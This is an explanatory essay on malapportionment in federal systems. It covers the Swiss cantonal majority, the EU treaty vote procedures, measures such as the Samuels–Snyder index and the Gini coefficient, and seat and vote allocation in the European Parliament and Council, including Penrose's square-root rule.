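In 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the 2016 result because the government had badly understated how many couples paid the penalty. In all four cases the small cantons' extra weight made no difference, because a double majority lets the cantons block a change but not impose one.

### The Responsible Business Initiative

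The initiative put to the vote in November 2020 would have required Swiss companies to respect human rights and environmental standards abroad. Switzerland is home to many multinational firms, including some of the world's largest commodity traders. According to Constitutional Change's *Swiss votations on November 29, 2020*, a person harmed by a Swiss company's foreign subsidiary could have sued the parent company in a Swiss court, and the company could have escaped liability by proving that it had taken due care. The duty of care itself would have extended to suppliers and business partners.

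A coalition of 130 human rights and environmental organisations supported the proposal, along with many churches and some businesses. The government, the parliamentary majority and most large companies opposed it. They argued that such liability was unusual internationally, would drive firms away and might discourage investment in poor countries. The two sides also disagreed about whether the proposal would affect small companies, although the text required parliament to take those companies' situation into account.

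Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *A narrow defeat for Switzerland’s referendum on corporate responsibility*, which favours the initiative, blames misleading advertising by business groups for a fall in support during the last year of the campaign. Parliament had also prepared a milder law that would take effect if the initiative failed, so voters who wanted some action could vote no and still get it. That law required companies to report on their conduct and take more care over minerals from conflict zones, but left out the initiative's new liability for harm abroad.

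Turnout was 47%. The initiative won the popular vote by about 37,500 votes, or 50.7% to 49.3%, but only 8½ of the 23 cantonal votes were in favour. Zurich, Bern, Basel-City, Ticino and most of the French-speaking cantons voted yes, while rural German-speaking cantons mostly voted no. The initiative fell 3½ cantonal votes short of a majority, so parliament's law came into force instead. Supporters submitted signatures for a new version in 2025.

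The justice minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, praised the double majority afterwards for protecting minority regions. But French and Italian speakers are also minorities in Switzerland, and most of their cantons were on the losing side. The rule protected people in small cantons, a different group from the country's linguistic minorities. The initiative also didn't threaten the powers of small cantons in particular, since it would have regulated companies wherever they had their headquarters.

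### Changing the rule

The result revived several old proposals. Swissinfo lists abolishing the cantonal majority requirement, letting a popular majority of 55% override the cantons, and giving large cantons three votes, medium ones two and small ones one. This last scale would be a form of degressive proportionality, like Pinckney's plan for the American Senate. Swissinfo also mentions raising the required cantonal majority from a half to two-thirds, which on its face would make amendments harder to pass. Reformers would presumably prefer a rule that the cantons can overrule voters only if two-thirds of cantons vote no.

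With a 55% override, the financial reform of 1970 would have been the only one of the ten defeated proposals to pass. If a veto had needed two-thirds of the cantonal votes, all ten except the price controls of 1955 would have passed.

But any such reform would itself be a constitutional amendment, which needs a majority of cantons. About two-thirds of the cantonal votes belong to cantons with fewer people per vote than average, so several of these cantons would have to vote to reduce their own weight. Constitutional Change considers reform highly unlikely for this reason.

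### The cantons and the European treaties

In 2026 the Swiss were arguing about whether a treaty needed the cantons' majority at all. Switzerland is not a member of the European Union but has access to parts of its market through bilateral agreements. A new package, known as Bilaterals III, would update the agreements on free movement and transport, among others, and create procedures for adopting new EU law and settling disputes. Parliament had three options:

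1. **An optional referendum.** Opponents would have to collect signatures, and a majority of voters would decide.
2. **A mandatory treaty referendum "sui generis"**, meaning of its own kind. Voters and cantons would both have to approve, on the theory that the treaty matters as much as a constitutional amendment. The constitution does not mention this category, but parliament used it in 1992 for the European Economic Area, a closer association with the EU's market.
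3. **A constitutional amendment authorising the treaties.** This would also require both majorities, without relying on an unwritten category.

The Federal Council, which negotiated the package, chose the optional referendum in April 2025. It argues in *‘Constitutional amendment concerning Bilaterals III’ parliamentary initiative* (2026) that the constitution provides for this kind of vote and that earlier bilateral agreements went through the same procedure. It adds that writing the treaties into the constitution would be unprecedented and might set a precedent. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs also points to a 2012 vote in which 75.3% rejected an initiative to make referendums mandatory for more treaties.

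These are respectable legal arguments, but Le News' *Swiss government favours simple majority vote on EU deal* (2025) reports that the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, acknowledged that tactics had also played a part in the cabinet's discussions, since the deal might struggle to win a double majority.

The right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP) opposes the package and wants it to require a majority of both voters and cantons. It told the government in 2025 that this was necessary because the treaties would in substance change at least two articles of the constitution, including one on limiting immigration. A committee of the Council of States proposed the amendment partly to settle that doubt. *EU deal before the ballot box* (Marjanović, 2026) explains that a new constitutional provision approving the treaties would take precedence over the older immigration article if the two conflicted.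 Swissinfo reported that the committee split six to six and its president broke the tie.

The cantons' governments did not ask for the extra protection. According to Swissinfo, they approved the package by 21 votes to 4 and the optional referendum by 15 to 10 at a joint meeting, with one abstention each time. Half-cantons have a full vote at these meetings.

The Council of States disagreed with them. It first backed the package in principle by 29 votes to 15 (Swissinfo, *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package*, 2026). On 30 September it voted 23 to 17, with three abstentions, to require the approval of voters and cantons (*EU-Paket soll laut Ständerat Volk und Ständen vorgelegt werden*, 2026). Members supported both a referendum clause in the legislation and a separate constitutional amendment (Le News, *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal*, 2026). Even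 if all 15 opponents of the package voted for the double majority, at least six of the package's supporters must have done so too, so tactics cannot explain the whole result.

The choice of rule could decide the outcome. By one estimate, the package would need about 58% of the popular vote to win a majority of cantons, which is higher than any share the cantons have yet overruled. Membership of the United Nations passed in 2002 with 54.6% of voters and exactly the twelve cantonal votes it needed. But votes on Europe have divided the cantons unusually sharply. In 1992, membership of the European Economic Area won 49.7% of voters but only seven of the 23 cantonal votes. So 58% may be somewhat too high, but a narrow popular majority would probably not win a majority of cantons.

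A poll reported by Swissinfo found 46% in favour of the treaties and 40% against. Excluding the undecided, support was about 53%, enough to win an optional referendum but probably too little for a double majority. In the same poll, 43% preferred requiring only a popular majority, while 39% wanted to require a majority of cantons as well. A separate survey by the research institute Sotomo found 59% support for the bilateral agreements.

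In November the National Council's Political Institutions Committee recommended requiring a majority of cantons for the main part of the package, as Meier (2026) reports in *Nationalratskommission will Volks- und Ständemehr für Bilaterale III*. Two days later the council's Foreign Affairs Committee, the lead committee on the package, opposed this requirement, according to *Federführende Nationalratskommission gegen Ständemehr beim EU-Paket* (2026).

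On 7 December the full National Council voted 120 to 70, with five abstentions, to take up that part of the package. Südostschweiz's *Nationalrat will neue Verträge mit EU im Detail beraten* calls this a first hurdle, with the detailed debate to follow in the next few days. The council had not yet voted on the cantons' majority. Both houses must approve the constitutional amendment before it can go to voters and cantons, so the National Council could still stop it.

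The same day, the Council of States used its ordinary legislative power against a separate electricity agreement with the EU. It voted 21 to 19, with five abstentions, not to take up the agreement, as Hagen (2026) reports in *Ständerat lehnt Stromabkommen mit EU ab*. The National Council can still consider it, but a second refusal by the Council of States would end it without a referendum.

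## Measuring unequal votes and how they grow

Critics of the Swiss cantonal majority often compare Appenzell Inner Rhodes with Zurich, and critics of the American Senate compare Wyoming with California. These comparisons use only the two most extreme units in a federation and leave out everyone who lives in the others. Political scientists have other measures of malapportionment, the mismatch between units' shares of seats and their shares of population. The choice of measure matters, because since 1901 the Australian Senate has become much less equal by one measure and slightly more equal by another.

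### Four measures

Suppose a federation has three units: Hill, with 100,000 people; Vale, with 300,000; and Port, with 600,000. Each elects one senator.

**The ratio of people per seat** is the number of people per seat in the largest unit divided by the number in the smallest. Port has 600,000 and Hill has 100,000, so the ratio is 6. This is the easiest measure to explain, but Vale could double in size without affecting it. De Mouzon, Laurent and Le Breton (2020), in *"One Man, One Vote" Part 2*, make this criticism of any measure based only on the two extremes.

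To find **the smallest population share that can elect a majority**, we add up the units' populations from smallest to largest until those units hold more than half the seats. Hill and Vale have two of the three seats and 40% of the people. De Mouzon and colleagues use exactly half the seats and allow part of a unit to count, which gives 25% here. The two versions nearly agree in a chamber with many units. Both describe a worst case, because Hill and Vale may have nothing in common and may never vote together.

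**Half the sum of the absolute differences.** This is the index that the political scientists David Samuels and Richard Snyder used. If *s* is a unit's share of the seats and *p* its share of the population, then:

Index = ½ × Σ |*s* − *p*|

Each unit in the example has 33.3% of the seats. The differences are 23.3 percentage points for Hill, 3.3 for Vale and 26.7 for Port. They add up to 53.3 points, and half of that is 26.7 points, which gives an index of 0.27. This means that about 27% of the seats would have to move from overrepresented units to underrepresented ones to make the chamber proportional. Beramendi, Boix and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distorted Democracies* that the index doesn't account for relative differences. A unit with 2% of the seats and 1% of the people adds as much to it as a unit with 41% of the seats and 40% of the people, although the first has twice its fair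 share and the second only slightly more than its fair share.

**The Gini coefficient.** Economists use this to measure inequality of income, and here representation takes the place of income. Divide each unit's seat share by its population share to get its residents' representation relative to the average, which is 3.33 in Hill, 1.11 in Vale and 0.56 in Port. Then compare every pair of units, *j* and *k*:

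Gini = ½ × Σⱼ Σₖ *p*ⱼ *p*ₖ |*s*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ − *s*ₖ/*p*ₖ|

The double sum includes each pair twice, which cancels the factor of one half. Hill and Vale contribute 0.1 × 0.3 × 2.22, or 0.07. Hill and Port contribute 0.17, and Vale and Port contribute 0.10, for a total of 0.33. The result depends on every unit, but it doesn't show where the inequality lies. As *The Census and the Second Law* (2017) explains, many different distributions have the same Gini coefficient.

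Moving people around the invented federation shows what each measure misses.

| Hill, Vale and Port (thousands) | Ratio | Smallest share for a majority | Index | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 300, 600 | 6 | 40% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 125, 125, 750 | 6 | 25% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 200, 200, 600 | 3 | 40% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 50, 400, 550 | 11 | 45% | 0.28 | 0.33 |

In the second row the ratio is still 6, although a quarter of the people can now elect a majority. In the third, 100,000 people have moved from Vale to Hill. This halves the ratio and lowers the Gini coefficient but does not change the other two measures, because both units are still overrepresented. In the last row the Gini coefficient is the same as in the first, but the ratio has nearly doubled.

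The ratio is also the only one of these measures that can rise without limit. In a federation of two units with equal seats, the index is 0.49 when one unit has 99 times as many people as the other, and it can never reach 0.5, however large the gap. The index therefore hardly distinguishes one very unequal pair of groups from another.

None of the four measures accounts for the chamber's powers or for who lives in each unit. *One Person, How Many Votes?* (Kennedy-Shaffer, 2025) proposes measures of distortion in American elections that apply to demographic groups instead of places.

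### Comparing upper chambers

Samuels and Snyder (2001), in *The Value of a Vote*, calculated their index for 78 countries and looked for national characteristics associated with high values. Among the 25 upper chambers in their sample, malapportionment was highest in federations and large countries.

*The territorial aspect of second chambers in Latin American federal countries* (Fernandes, 2022) reprints some of the values. Argentina's Senate ranked first at 0.49, Brazil's second at 0.40 and the American Senate fifth at 0.36. *Bargaining in Bicameral Legislatures* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ting, 2002) lists the worst cases, evidently in descending order, with Switzerland sixth and Australia tenth, so both fall between the American figure and that of Mexico, which ranked thirteenth at 0.23. The same formula applied to population figures for 2020 and 2021 gives 0.35 for Switzerland and 0.30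 for Australia.

The senates of Argentina and Brazil score as more unequal than that of the United States, although all three countries give each province or state the same number of senators. The inequality therefore also depends on how people are spread among the units. Well over a third of Argentines, for example, live in one province, Buenos Aires.

The newer figures are similar. Beramendi and colleagues report an average of 0.26 across 58 upper-house elections in 13 countries, compared with 0.06 for lower houses. Moran (2022), in *Engineered Majorities*, covers 49 upper chambers. The American Senate again scores 0.36 but ranks only ninth, probably because her list is nearly twice as long. It ranks higher on other measures, such as the population ratio between the largest and smallest states. Moran puts this at 74 to 1, the fifth highest, which is somewhat more than the 2020 census gives.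 She also asks how few seats a majority of the population might have. In the United States, the nine largest states contain just over half the people and elect 18 of the 100 senators.

Rankings also depend on which countries are in the comparison. Stepan and Linz (2011), in *Comparative Perspectives on Inequality and the Quality of Democracy*, used a Gini index to compare the upper houses of eight federations, all long-standing democracies with advanced economies. Bell (2015) reports in *Constitutional Correlations* that the American Senate was the most unequal of the eight.

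### From the founding to the latest census

The first American census, in 1790, counted 821,000 people in Virginia and 59,000 in Delaware, a ratio of 13.9 to 1. The Virginia figure includes Kentucky, which the census listed separately although it was still part of Virginia. Without Kentucky, the ratio is 12.7 to 1.

These totals count enslaved people in full, although only three-fifths of them counted towards seats in the House of Representatives. Enslaved people made up 37% of Virginia's population and 15% of Delaware's, so the ratio among free people was only about 10 to 1. The census left out "Indians not taxed", which in practice meant nearly all Native Americans. The 2020 census, which had no such exclusion, counted 39.5 million people in California and 577,000 in Wyoming, a ratio of 68.5 to 1.

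New South Wales had 1,355,000 people in 1901 and Tasmania had 172,000, a ratio of 7.9. These figures leave out most Aboriginal people because section 127 of the Australian constitution, which voters repealed in 1967, excluded "aboriginal natives" from population counts. The omission was only a few thousand people in New South Wales and barely affects the ratio, but it was much larger in Queensland and Western Australia. By the 2021 census, which included Aboriginal people, New South Wales had 8.07 million people and Tasmania had 558,000, a ratio of 14.5. The University of Melbourne's *Extra senators for ACT and NT will benefit left but increase malapportionment* gives almost the same ratio, with 21 senators per million people in Tasmania and 1.5 in New South Wales.

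Switzerland's half-cantons complicate the comparison because they have one seat each instead of two. In 1850 the largest canton was Bern, with 458,000 people. Appenzell Inner Rhodes had the fewest people, 11,300, but Uri had fewer per seat, with 14,500 people and two seats. Bern had 31.6 times as many people per seat as Uri. At the end of 2020 the extremes were Zurich, with 1.55 million people and two seats, and Appenzell Inner Rhodes, with 16,300 people and one seat. Zurich had 95 times as many people but 47.7 times as many per seat.

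The Swiss count left out no enslaved or Indigenous population, but it included foreign residents, who cannot vote in federal referendums. Their share of the population grew from about 3% in 1850 to about a quarter in 2020. Zurich has a larger share of foreigners than Appenzell Inner Rhodes, so the gap between the two cantons is smaller among voters than among residents. This is probably why Swissinfo says a vote in Appenzell Inner Rhodes is worth 40 times as much as one in Zurich, and not 48 times.

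| Units compared | Year | Ratio of people per seat | Index for the whole chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia and Delaware | 1790 | 13.9 | 0.27 |
| California and Wyoming | 2020 | 68.5 | 0.36 |
| New South Wales and Tasmania | 1901 | 7.9 | 0.34 |
| New South Wales and Tasmania | 2021 | 14.5 | 0.30 |
| Bern and Uri | 1850 | 31.6 | 0.32 |
| Zurich and Appenzell Inner Rhodes | 2020 | 47.7 | 0.35 |

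The ratio rose in all three federations, but the index fell in Australia. In 1901 two states had 68% of the people and a third of the Senate seats. Since then Queensland has grown tenfold and Western Australia fourteenfold, so the population is now spread more evenly among the mainland states, even though Tasmania has fallen further behind New South Wales.

The measures diverge even more in American history. In 1900 New York had 7.3 million people, and Nevada had 42,000 after its silver mines declined.

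| United States | 1790 | 1900 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 13 | 45 | 50 |
| Ratio, largest state to smallest | 13.9 | 172 | 68.5 |
| Smallest share that can elect a Senate majority | 26.9% | 18.4% | 17.6% |
| Index | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The ratio was two and a half times as high in 1900 as it is now, and it has stayed between about 59 and 69 at every census since 1970. The other three measures, however, were a little better in 1900 than in 2020. Nevada's tiny population in 1900 made the ratio very high, but its two senators made little difference to the Senate as a whole.

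The 1790 figure also shows that the debate in Philadelphia was well informed. James Wilson estimated the same share at 24 ninetieths, or 26.7%, and it was 26.9% in the census three years later.

### What makes the ratio grow

The ratio between two populations grows whenever the larger one grows faster, and even a small difference in growth rates can make the ratio large if it lasts. Between 1901 and 2021, the population of New South Wales grew about half a percentage point a year faster than Tasmania's. At that rate the ratio doubles roughly every 140 years, with no mathematical upper limit.

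Cities account for much of the difference. Immigrants to Australia have mostly settled in the mainland capitals, and young Tasmanians have long left the island for work. Zurich became an industrial and then a financial centre, and its canton's population has grown sixfold since 1850. Uri, a mountain canton with little flat land, has grown to two and a half times its 1850 population, and Appenzell Inner Rhodes has grown by less than half.

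In the United States, the admission of new states mattered more. Virginia now has only 8.7 times as many people as Delaware, a smaller ratio than in 1790. Virginia has lost territory since then, but adding back Kentucky and West Virginia would raise the ratio only to about 15, close to where it started. Among the thirteen founding states, the largest ratio today is 20 to 1, between New York and Delaware. Most of the increase to 68.5 therefore comes from states admitted later.

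Some of those states were tiny when they joined. The Northwest Ordinance had promised admission to a territory north of the Ohio once it had 60,000 free inhabitants. Congress admitted Nevada in 1864 with fewer people than that, and Wyoming in 1890, when the census counted about 63,000 people there. A state's population at admission was also a poor guide to its later size. The census of 1850 recorded about 93,000 people in California and 92,000 in Delaware. (California's true figure was higher, because officials lost the returns from three counties, including San Francisco.) California now has 40 times Delaware's population. Georgians had expected their state to become a large one. It ranked eleventh of the thirteen by population in 1790 and now ranks eighth of fifty.

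### Why nothing corrects it

Lower houses routinely remedy unequal votes after each census, when officials move seats from slow-growing places to fast-growing ones or redraw the districts. Moran identifies three features that prevent this in chambers like the American Senate: the constitution requires seats for existing regions, it fixes the number for each, and the regions' boundaries do not move.

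A federation could in principle change any of these, but the amendment rules in the United States, Australia and Switzerland let the units that benefit from the current arrangement block the change.

The other possibility is to redraw the units, as David Brearley suggested in 1787. The Constitution lets a state divide only if its legislature and Congress both agree. California could gain senators by splitting into several states, so senators voting on the split would be deciding whether to dilute their own influence. Switzerland divided its then second-largest canton when Jura left Bern, but it did so to settle a regional conflict, and Jura is now one of the smaller cantons.

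Moran cites research finding that malapportionment tends to last and to get worse. The American and Australian figures suggest that it does not always get worse. Population shifts sometimes make a chamber more equal, as the growth of Queensland and Western Australia did. But that is luck, and a federation that relies on it has no way to respond when the next shift makes the chamber less equal.

### An old bargain at a new ratio

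The large states agreed to equal seats in 1787, when the ratio was about 14 to 1, but that agreement does not obviously justify equal seats at 68 to 1. International law has a rule for a similar problem. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, a country may withdraw from a treaty because circumstances have changed only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. The American Constitution is not a treaty, but someone who regards it as a compact between states can reasonably ask whether the growth in the ratio would meet similar conditions.

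The large states would have trouble meeting the first condition. Madison's warning about new states and Gerry's attempt to cap their seats in the House show that the delegates expected the balance to change, though they didn't foresee by how much. They still set no time limit on the guarantee of equal seats.

Whether the change is radical depends on the measure. The ratio between the largest and smallest states is five times what it was. The smallest share of the population that can elect a Senate majority has fallen from 27% to 18%, a serious but much smaller change. For residents of the largest state, the relevant measure is probably their representation relative to the national average. A Virginian in 1790 had 36% of the average and a Californian in 2020 had 17%, so they have lost representation, but less than the ratio suggests. Much of the rise in the ratio comes from greater overrepresentation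 of the smallest state. Delaware's residents had five times the average representation in 1790, and Wyoming's now have more than eleven times.

A higher ratio also strengthens one argument for the bargain. A unit with a fourteenth of its largest neighbour's population has some influence in a proportional chamber, and a unit with a sixty-eighth has hardly any. If the purpose of equal seats is to protect small units from being outvoted, they need the protection more as the gap widens, at the same time as it costs everyone else more. So a change in the ratio cannot by itself show that equal seats have stopped being justified. (Whether they do protect small units is a separate question.)

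Consent is the weaker part of the case. The founding states' agreement covers only those states, and the gap among them has grown only from 14 to 20. The much larger gap between California and Wyoming resulted from Congress's later decisions about which territories to admit and with what borders. Members from large states took part in those decisions, often for party advantage, and nobody asked their voters to approve a ratio. Moran suggests that a constitution can give small units a strong guarantee to secure the founding agreement, but should also include some way to move away from that guarantee. The delegates in Philadelphia could have set a ratio at which the states had to renegotiate, or a minimum population for new states, but did neither.

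## Weights between equal units and equal persons in the European Union

The European Union (EU) has 27 member states, ranging in population from Malta's 574,250 to Germany's 83.5 million. Larger members have more weight than smaller ones, but less than in proportion to their populations. Citizens elect the European Parliament, while the Council of the European Union consists of one minister from each national government. Most EU laws need the approval of both. The US Congress represents people in one house and states equally in the other, but the EU combines the two principles within each body.

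### Six seats for Malta, 96 for Germany

Article 14 of the Treaty on European Union limits the Parliament to 750 members plus a president. Each state must have between six and 96 seats, and representation must be "degressively proportional". The treaty does not define this phrase, but the European Council (2023), which consists of the member states' presidents and prime ministers and is separate from the Council, defined it by two conditions. A more populous state must be entitled to more seats than a less populous one, and each of its members must represent more people. Both conditions apply before seat numbers are rounded to whole numbers.

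The same decision set the Parliament's size at 720 for the term from 2024 to 2029, with six seats for Malta and 96 for Germany. Based on the official 2026 populations in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025), Malta has about 95,700 people per seat and Germany 869,800, a ratio of 9.1 to 1. If every state had the same number of seats, the ratio would be 145 to 1. On the same figures, the Parliament's malapportionment index is 0.15, compared with 0.36 for the American Senate.

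Strict proportionality would give Malta nine-tenths of a seat in the European Parliament. If Malta kept its six members and every other state had the same number of people per seat as Malta, the Parliament would need about 4,700 members.

The current seat numbers in the European Parliament come from negotiation. González Rodelas, López Carmona and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infrarrepresentación de España en la Unión Europea* that bargaining was easy for decades because each enlargement added seats. Germany had no more seats than France, Italy or the United Kingdom until 1994. Agreement became harder from 2004, when the Parliament had to shrink and some states lost members.

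Before the 2024 election, negotiators decided that no state should lose a seat. This helped Italy, whose population was falling. Spain got 61 seats, the fewest that would keep its population per seat below Italy's, but Spain was growing and the order soon reversed. On the 2026 figures, a Spanish member represents about 804,800 people and an Italian member 784,700, although Italy has ten million more inhabitants. González Rodelas and colleagues conclude that, on 2023 populations, the allocation already breached the treaty.

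They may be right about the treaty's purpose, but a breach is hard to prove under the official definition, which compares seats before rounding. A negotiated allocation has no unrounded numbers to compare. The European Council's decisions also omit population figures, so nobody can check them against either condition. Pukelsheim and Grimmett (2024) complain about this omission in *Power Compromise*.

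The European Council asked the Parliament to propose a permanent method by the end of 2026 and, if possible, a new allocation by the end of 2027. In January 2024 two members drafted a resolution that offered criteria but no formula, according to Agence Europe. A year later, Pukelsheim (2025) was still urging the Parliament, in *Five recommendations*, to settle the matter. By early December 2026 the Parliament had apparently not proposed a method. Any new allocation also needs the agreement of every government in the European Council, so Malta could veto it.

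Enlargement would make the problem more urgent. CEP's *Impact of Western Balkan Accession on the European Parliament* (2026) estimates that six Western Balkan countries would be due 62 seats. Adding those to the present 720 would exceed the treaty's limit by 31, so existing member states would have to give up seats.

### The Cambridge Compromise

In January 2011 the Parliament's constitutional affairs committee convened a group of mathematicians and political scientists in Cambridge to find a formula. They unanimously recommended one that gives every state the same number of base seats, adds seats in proportion to population, rounds up, and stops at 96. Pukelsheim and Grimmett apply it to a Parliament of 720 seats and the official populations for 2023:

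Seats = 5 + (population ÷ 754,000), rounded up, to a maximum of 96

Malta had 520,971 people. Dividing this by 754,000 gives 0.7, and adding the five base seats gives 5.7, which rounds up to six. Germany had 83,203,320 people, which gives 110.3 plus the five base seats, or 115.3, and the cap reduces this to 96.

| State | Result before rounding | Seats under the formula | Seats for 2024–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
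| Malta | 5.7 | 6 | 6 |
| Austria | 16.9 | 17 | 20 |
| France | 94.98 | 95 | 81 |
| Germany | 115.3 | 96 | 96 |

Each state's five base seats make the formula degressive, because a larger state divides them among more people. They double the seats that a state of 3.77 million people would get from population alone, but add only about 6% to Italy's.

The formula also shows why the official definition ignores rounding. Czechia had slightly more people than Sweden in 2023, so each Czech member should represent more people than each Swedish one. This holds for the unrounded figures of 19.06 seats for Czechia and 18.99 for Sweden, but rounding them up to 20 and 19 reverses the order.

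The European Council adopted a definition of this kind in 2013, but the Parliament did not accept the formula. González Rodelas and colleagues say this was mainly because 17 states would have lost seats. On the 2023 figures, 18 states would lose seats, nearly all of them small or middle-sized, while France would gain 14 seats. France would have almost as many seats as Germany, despite having 15 million fewer people, because only Germany reaches the cap.

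*European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise* (2011) reports a more principled objection from some members, that a linear formula rests on a misunderstanding of degressive proportionality. The formula gives a state one more seat for every additional 754,000 people, whatever its size. The critics presumably wanted each additional seat to require more people than the last. The treaty allows either reading, and the linear one satisfies the later definition of degressive proportionality.

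Pukelsheim and Grimmett now recommend a variant, the Power Compromise, that meets this objection. It gives each state four base seats, then raises its population to the power 0.8095 before allocating the remaining seats, which shrinks large populations more than small ones. Germany then gets 96 seats without a cap, and only seven seats move between states instead of 33. But the adjusted figures have no obvious meaning. Malta's 520,971 people become 42,439 "units", and Pukelsheim and Grimmett admit they cannot say what a unit is. A formula that few voters could follow may still be easier to defend than a negotiated allocation, since a government that wants more seats would have to argue for changing the rule for everyone.

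### Fifteen states and 65% of the people

The Council decides about 80% of its legislative work by qualified majority, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting system*. A proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, needs the support of at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27). Those states must also contain at least 65% of the EU's population, as Agence Europe's *Updated population figures of EU Member States for calculation of qualified majority* (2022) sets out. Like the Swiss double majority, the rule counts both units and people, although one minister casts each state's whole vote.

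Opponents can therefore block a proposal in two ways. Any thirteen states can block it, and the thirteen smallest contain only 9.6% of the population. A group of at least four states can also block it if together they contain more than 35% of the population.

Without that last requirement, Germany and France would need only one partner of modest size, such as Bulgaria, to block any proposal. Even Germany, France and Italy together, with 46.8% of the population, cannot block a measure that the other 24 states support, so a law can pass in the Council with the support of states containing only 53.2% of the people.

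The Council must usually be unanimous on subjects such as taxation and foreign policy. Amending the treaties also requires every state's consent. A small state can therefore veto some of the decisions that matter most to it, but it has much less influence over ordinary laws.

### Why votes differ from voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. When the EU's predecessor began work in 1958, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one, or 6% of the total. Proposals from the Commission needed twelve of the seventeen votes to pass. Luxembourg could decide the result only if the other states cast exactly eleven votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number.

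A member's voting power is how often it is decisive, meaning that changing its vote would change the outcome. The usual measure, the Penrose–Banzhaf index, treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely and counts the combinations in which the member is decisive.

*The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) finds that admitting the six Western Balkan countries would increase the voting power of the smallest current members, even though those members would share the Council with more states.

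### Penrose's square-root rule

In 1946 the British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose asked how much power each country should have if every citizen is to have the same influence on an assembly of countries. His argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that each citizen is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, independently of everyone else, and that each country's representative follows the majority at home.
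2. A citizen is decisive at home only when the other citizens split evenly. This happens half the time in a country of three voters and three-eighths of the time in a country of five. In a large country of *N* voters, the chance is about √(2/π*N*).
3. A country with a hundred times as many voters therefore gives each of them a tenth of the chance, not a hundredth.
4. A citizen's influence on the assembly is this chance multiplied by the chance that the country is decisive there. To make the product equal for everyone, each country's voting power should be proportional to the square root of its population.

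Germany has 145 times Malta's population, so by this argument it should have about twelve times Malta's voting power.

| Basis for weights | Germany's weight, with Malta's as 1 |
|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1 |
| Square root of population | 12 |
| Present seats in the European Parliament | 16 |
| Population | 145 |

Penrose's rule is about power, which, as Luxembourg's case shows, is not always proportional to votes. Power also depends on the quota, the share of votes that a proposal needs to pass. If the quota is 100%, every state has a veto and all have equal power, whatever their votes. With a quota close to half, the largest states tend to have a larger share of the power than of the votes.

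In 2004 Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków looked for a quota between these extremes at which power would match votes. Their plan, which the press called the Jagiellonian Compromise, gives each state votes in proportion to the square root of its population. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) puts the right quota at 62% for the 25 members the EU had in 2004 and 61.5% for 27. An approximate formula uses the square root of the total population, *P*, and the sum of the states' own square roots, *S*:

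Quota = ½ × (1 + √*P* ÷ *S*)

With the 2026 populations, the quota is 61.6%. Germany would have 10% of the votes and Malta 0.8%. When a new country joined, officials would only need to add the square root of its population and recalculate the quota.

According to *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008), about fifty scientists endorsed the square-root plan in an open letter to EU governments. Poland took up the plan in the 2007 treaty negotiations, partly because it would lose less power under it than under the double majority. Under the Treaty of Nice, then in force, Poland had 27 votes in the Council and Germany had 29, although Germany had more than twice as many people. The other governments kept the double majority and agreed only to delay it.

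### Do voters decide independently?

Penrose's result depends on citizens deciding independently. But they watch the same news, belong to the same parties and live through the same recessions, so their opinions are correlated.

Allowing for this can change the answer. Suppose that a country's level of support for a proposal is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and that each citizen then votes yes with that probability. In a country with *N* voters, where *N* is odd, the chance that the other voters split evenly is exactly 1 in *N*. Each voter in a country with a hundred times as many voters has a hundredth of that chance, so equal influence requires power in proportion to population. Germany should then have 145 times Malta's power rather than 12 times.

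In 2004, the political scientists Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi used American and European elections to test the assumption that voters are independent. If that were true, results in large electorates would nearly always be extremely close to 50%. They found far fewer close results, and the chance of casting the decisive vote fell roughly in proportion to the number of voters. This is strong evidence against the square-root rule as a description of citizens' influence.

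Defenders of the rule, including the voting theorists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, reply that it was never meant to describe how people actually vote. A constitution has to last while parties and alliances change, so its designers should ignore what they know about present opinion. This is a good reason not to reduce a state's votes because of its current alliances, but a weaker reason to assume that citizens vote independently of one another. Someone who knows nothing about future opinion could just as well treat every level of support as equally likely, which would lead to power proportional to population. Ignorance of future opinion is therefore no reason to prefer either model, and the election results favour the second.

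There is some evidence that power indices help explain bargaining among governments. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) cites research in which power politics explained as much as 90% of the distribution of the EU budget, though later work suggests a smaller effect. But this evidence concerns how ministers divide money in the Council, not whether citizens vote independently of one another, which the square-root rule assumes.

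The square root is easier to justify as a compromise. *Voting in the European Union*, an early statement of the plan, argues that it gives Germany some of the extra weight it wanted while keeping Spain and Poland among the large states. The square root is also simple to calculate and applies the same rule to every state. These are reasonable grounds for a compromise between equal states and equal citizens, but other formulas between the two would satisfy them as well.

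### The German court's objection

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined the European Parliament's unequal distribution of seats in its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* on the Lisbon Treaty, the source of the present rules. The court allowed Germany to ratify the treaty once the country had given its own parliament more say in EU decisions. The judges were unanimous on the result but divided seven to one on the reasoning.

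According to *The constitution says yes but to the Lisbon Treaty*, the Court placed the European Parliament between the equality of states in international law and the equality of voters in a democratic state. The Court thought that only the EU's character as an association of sovereign states could explain the unequal votes. Bieber (2009), in *An Association of Sovereign States*, summarises the outcome by saying that the Parliament fails a fundamental requirement of democracy but does not violate the German constitution.

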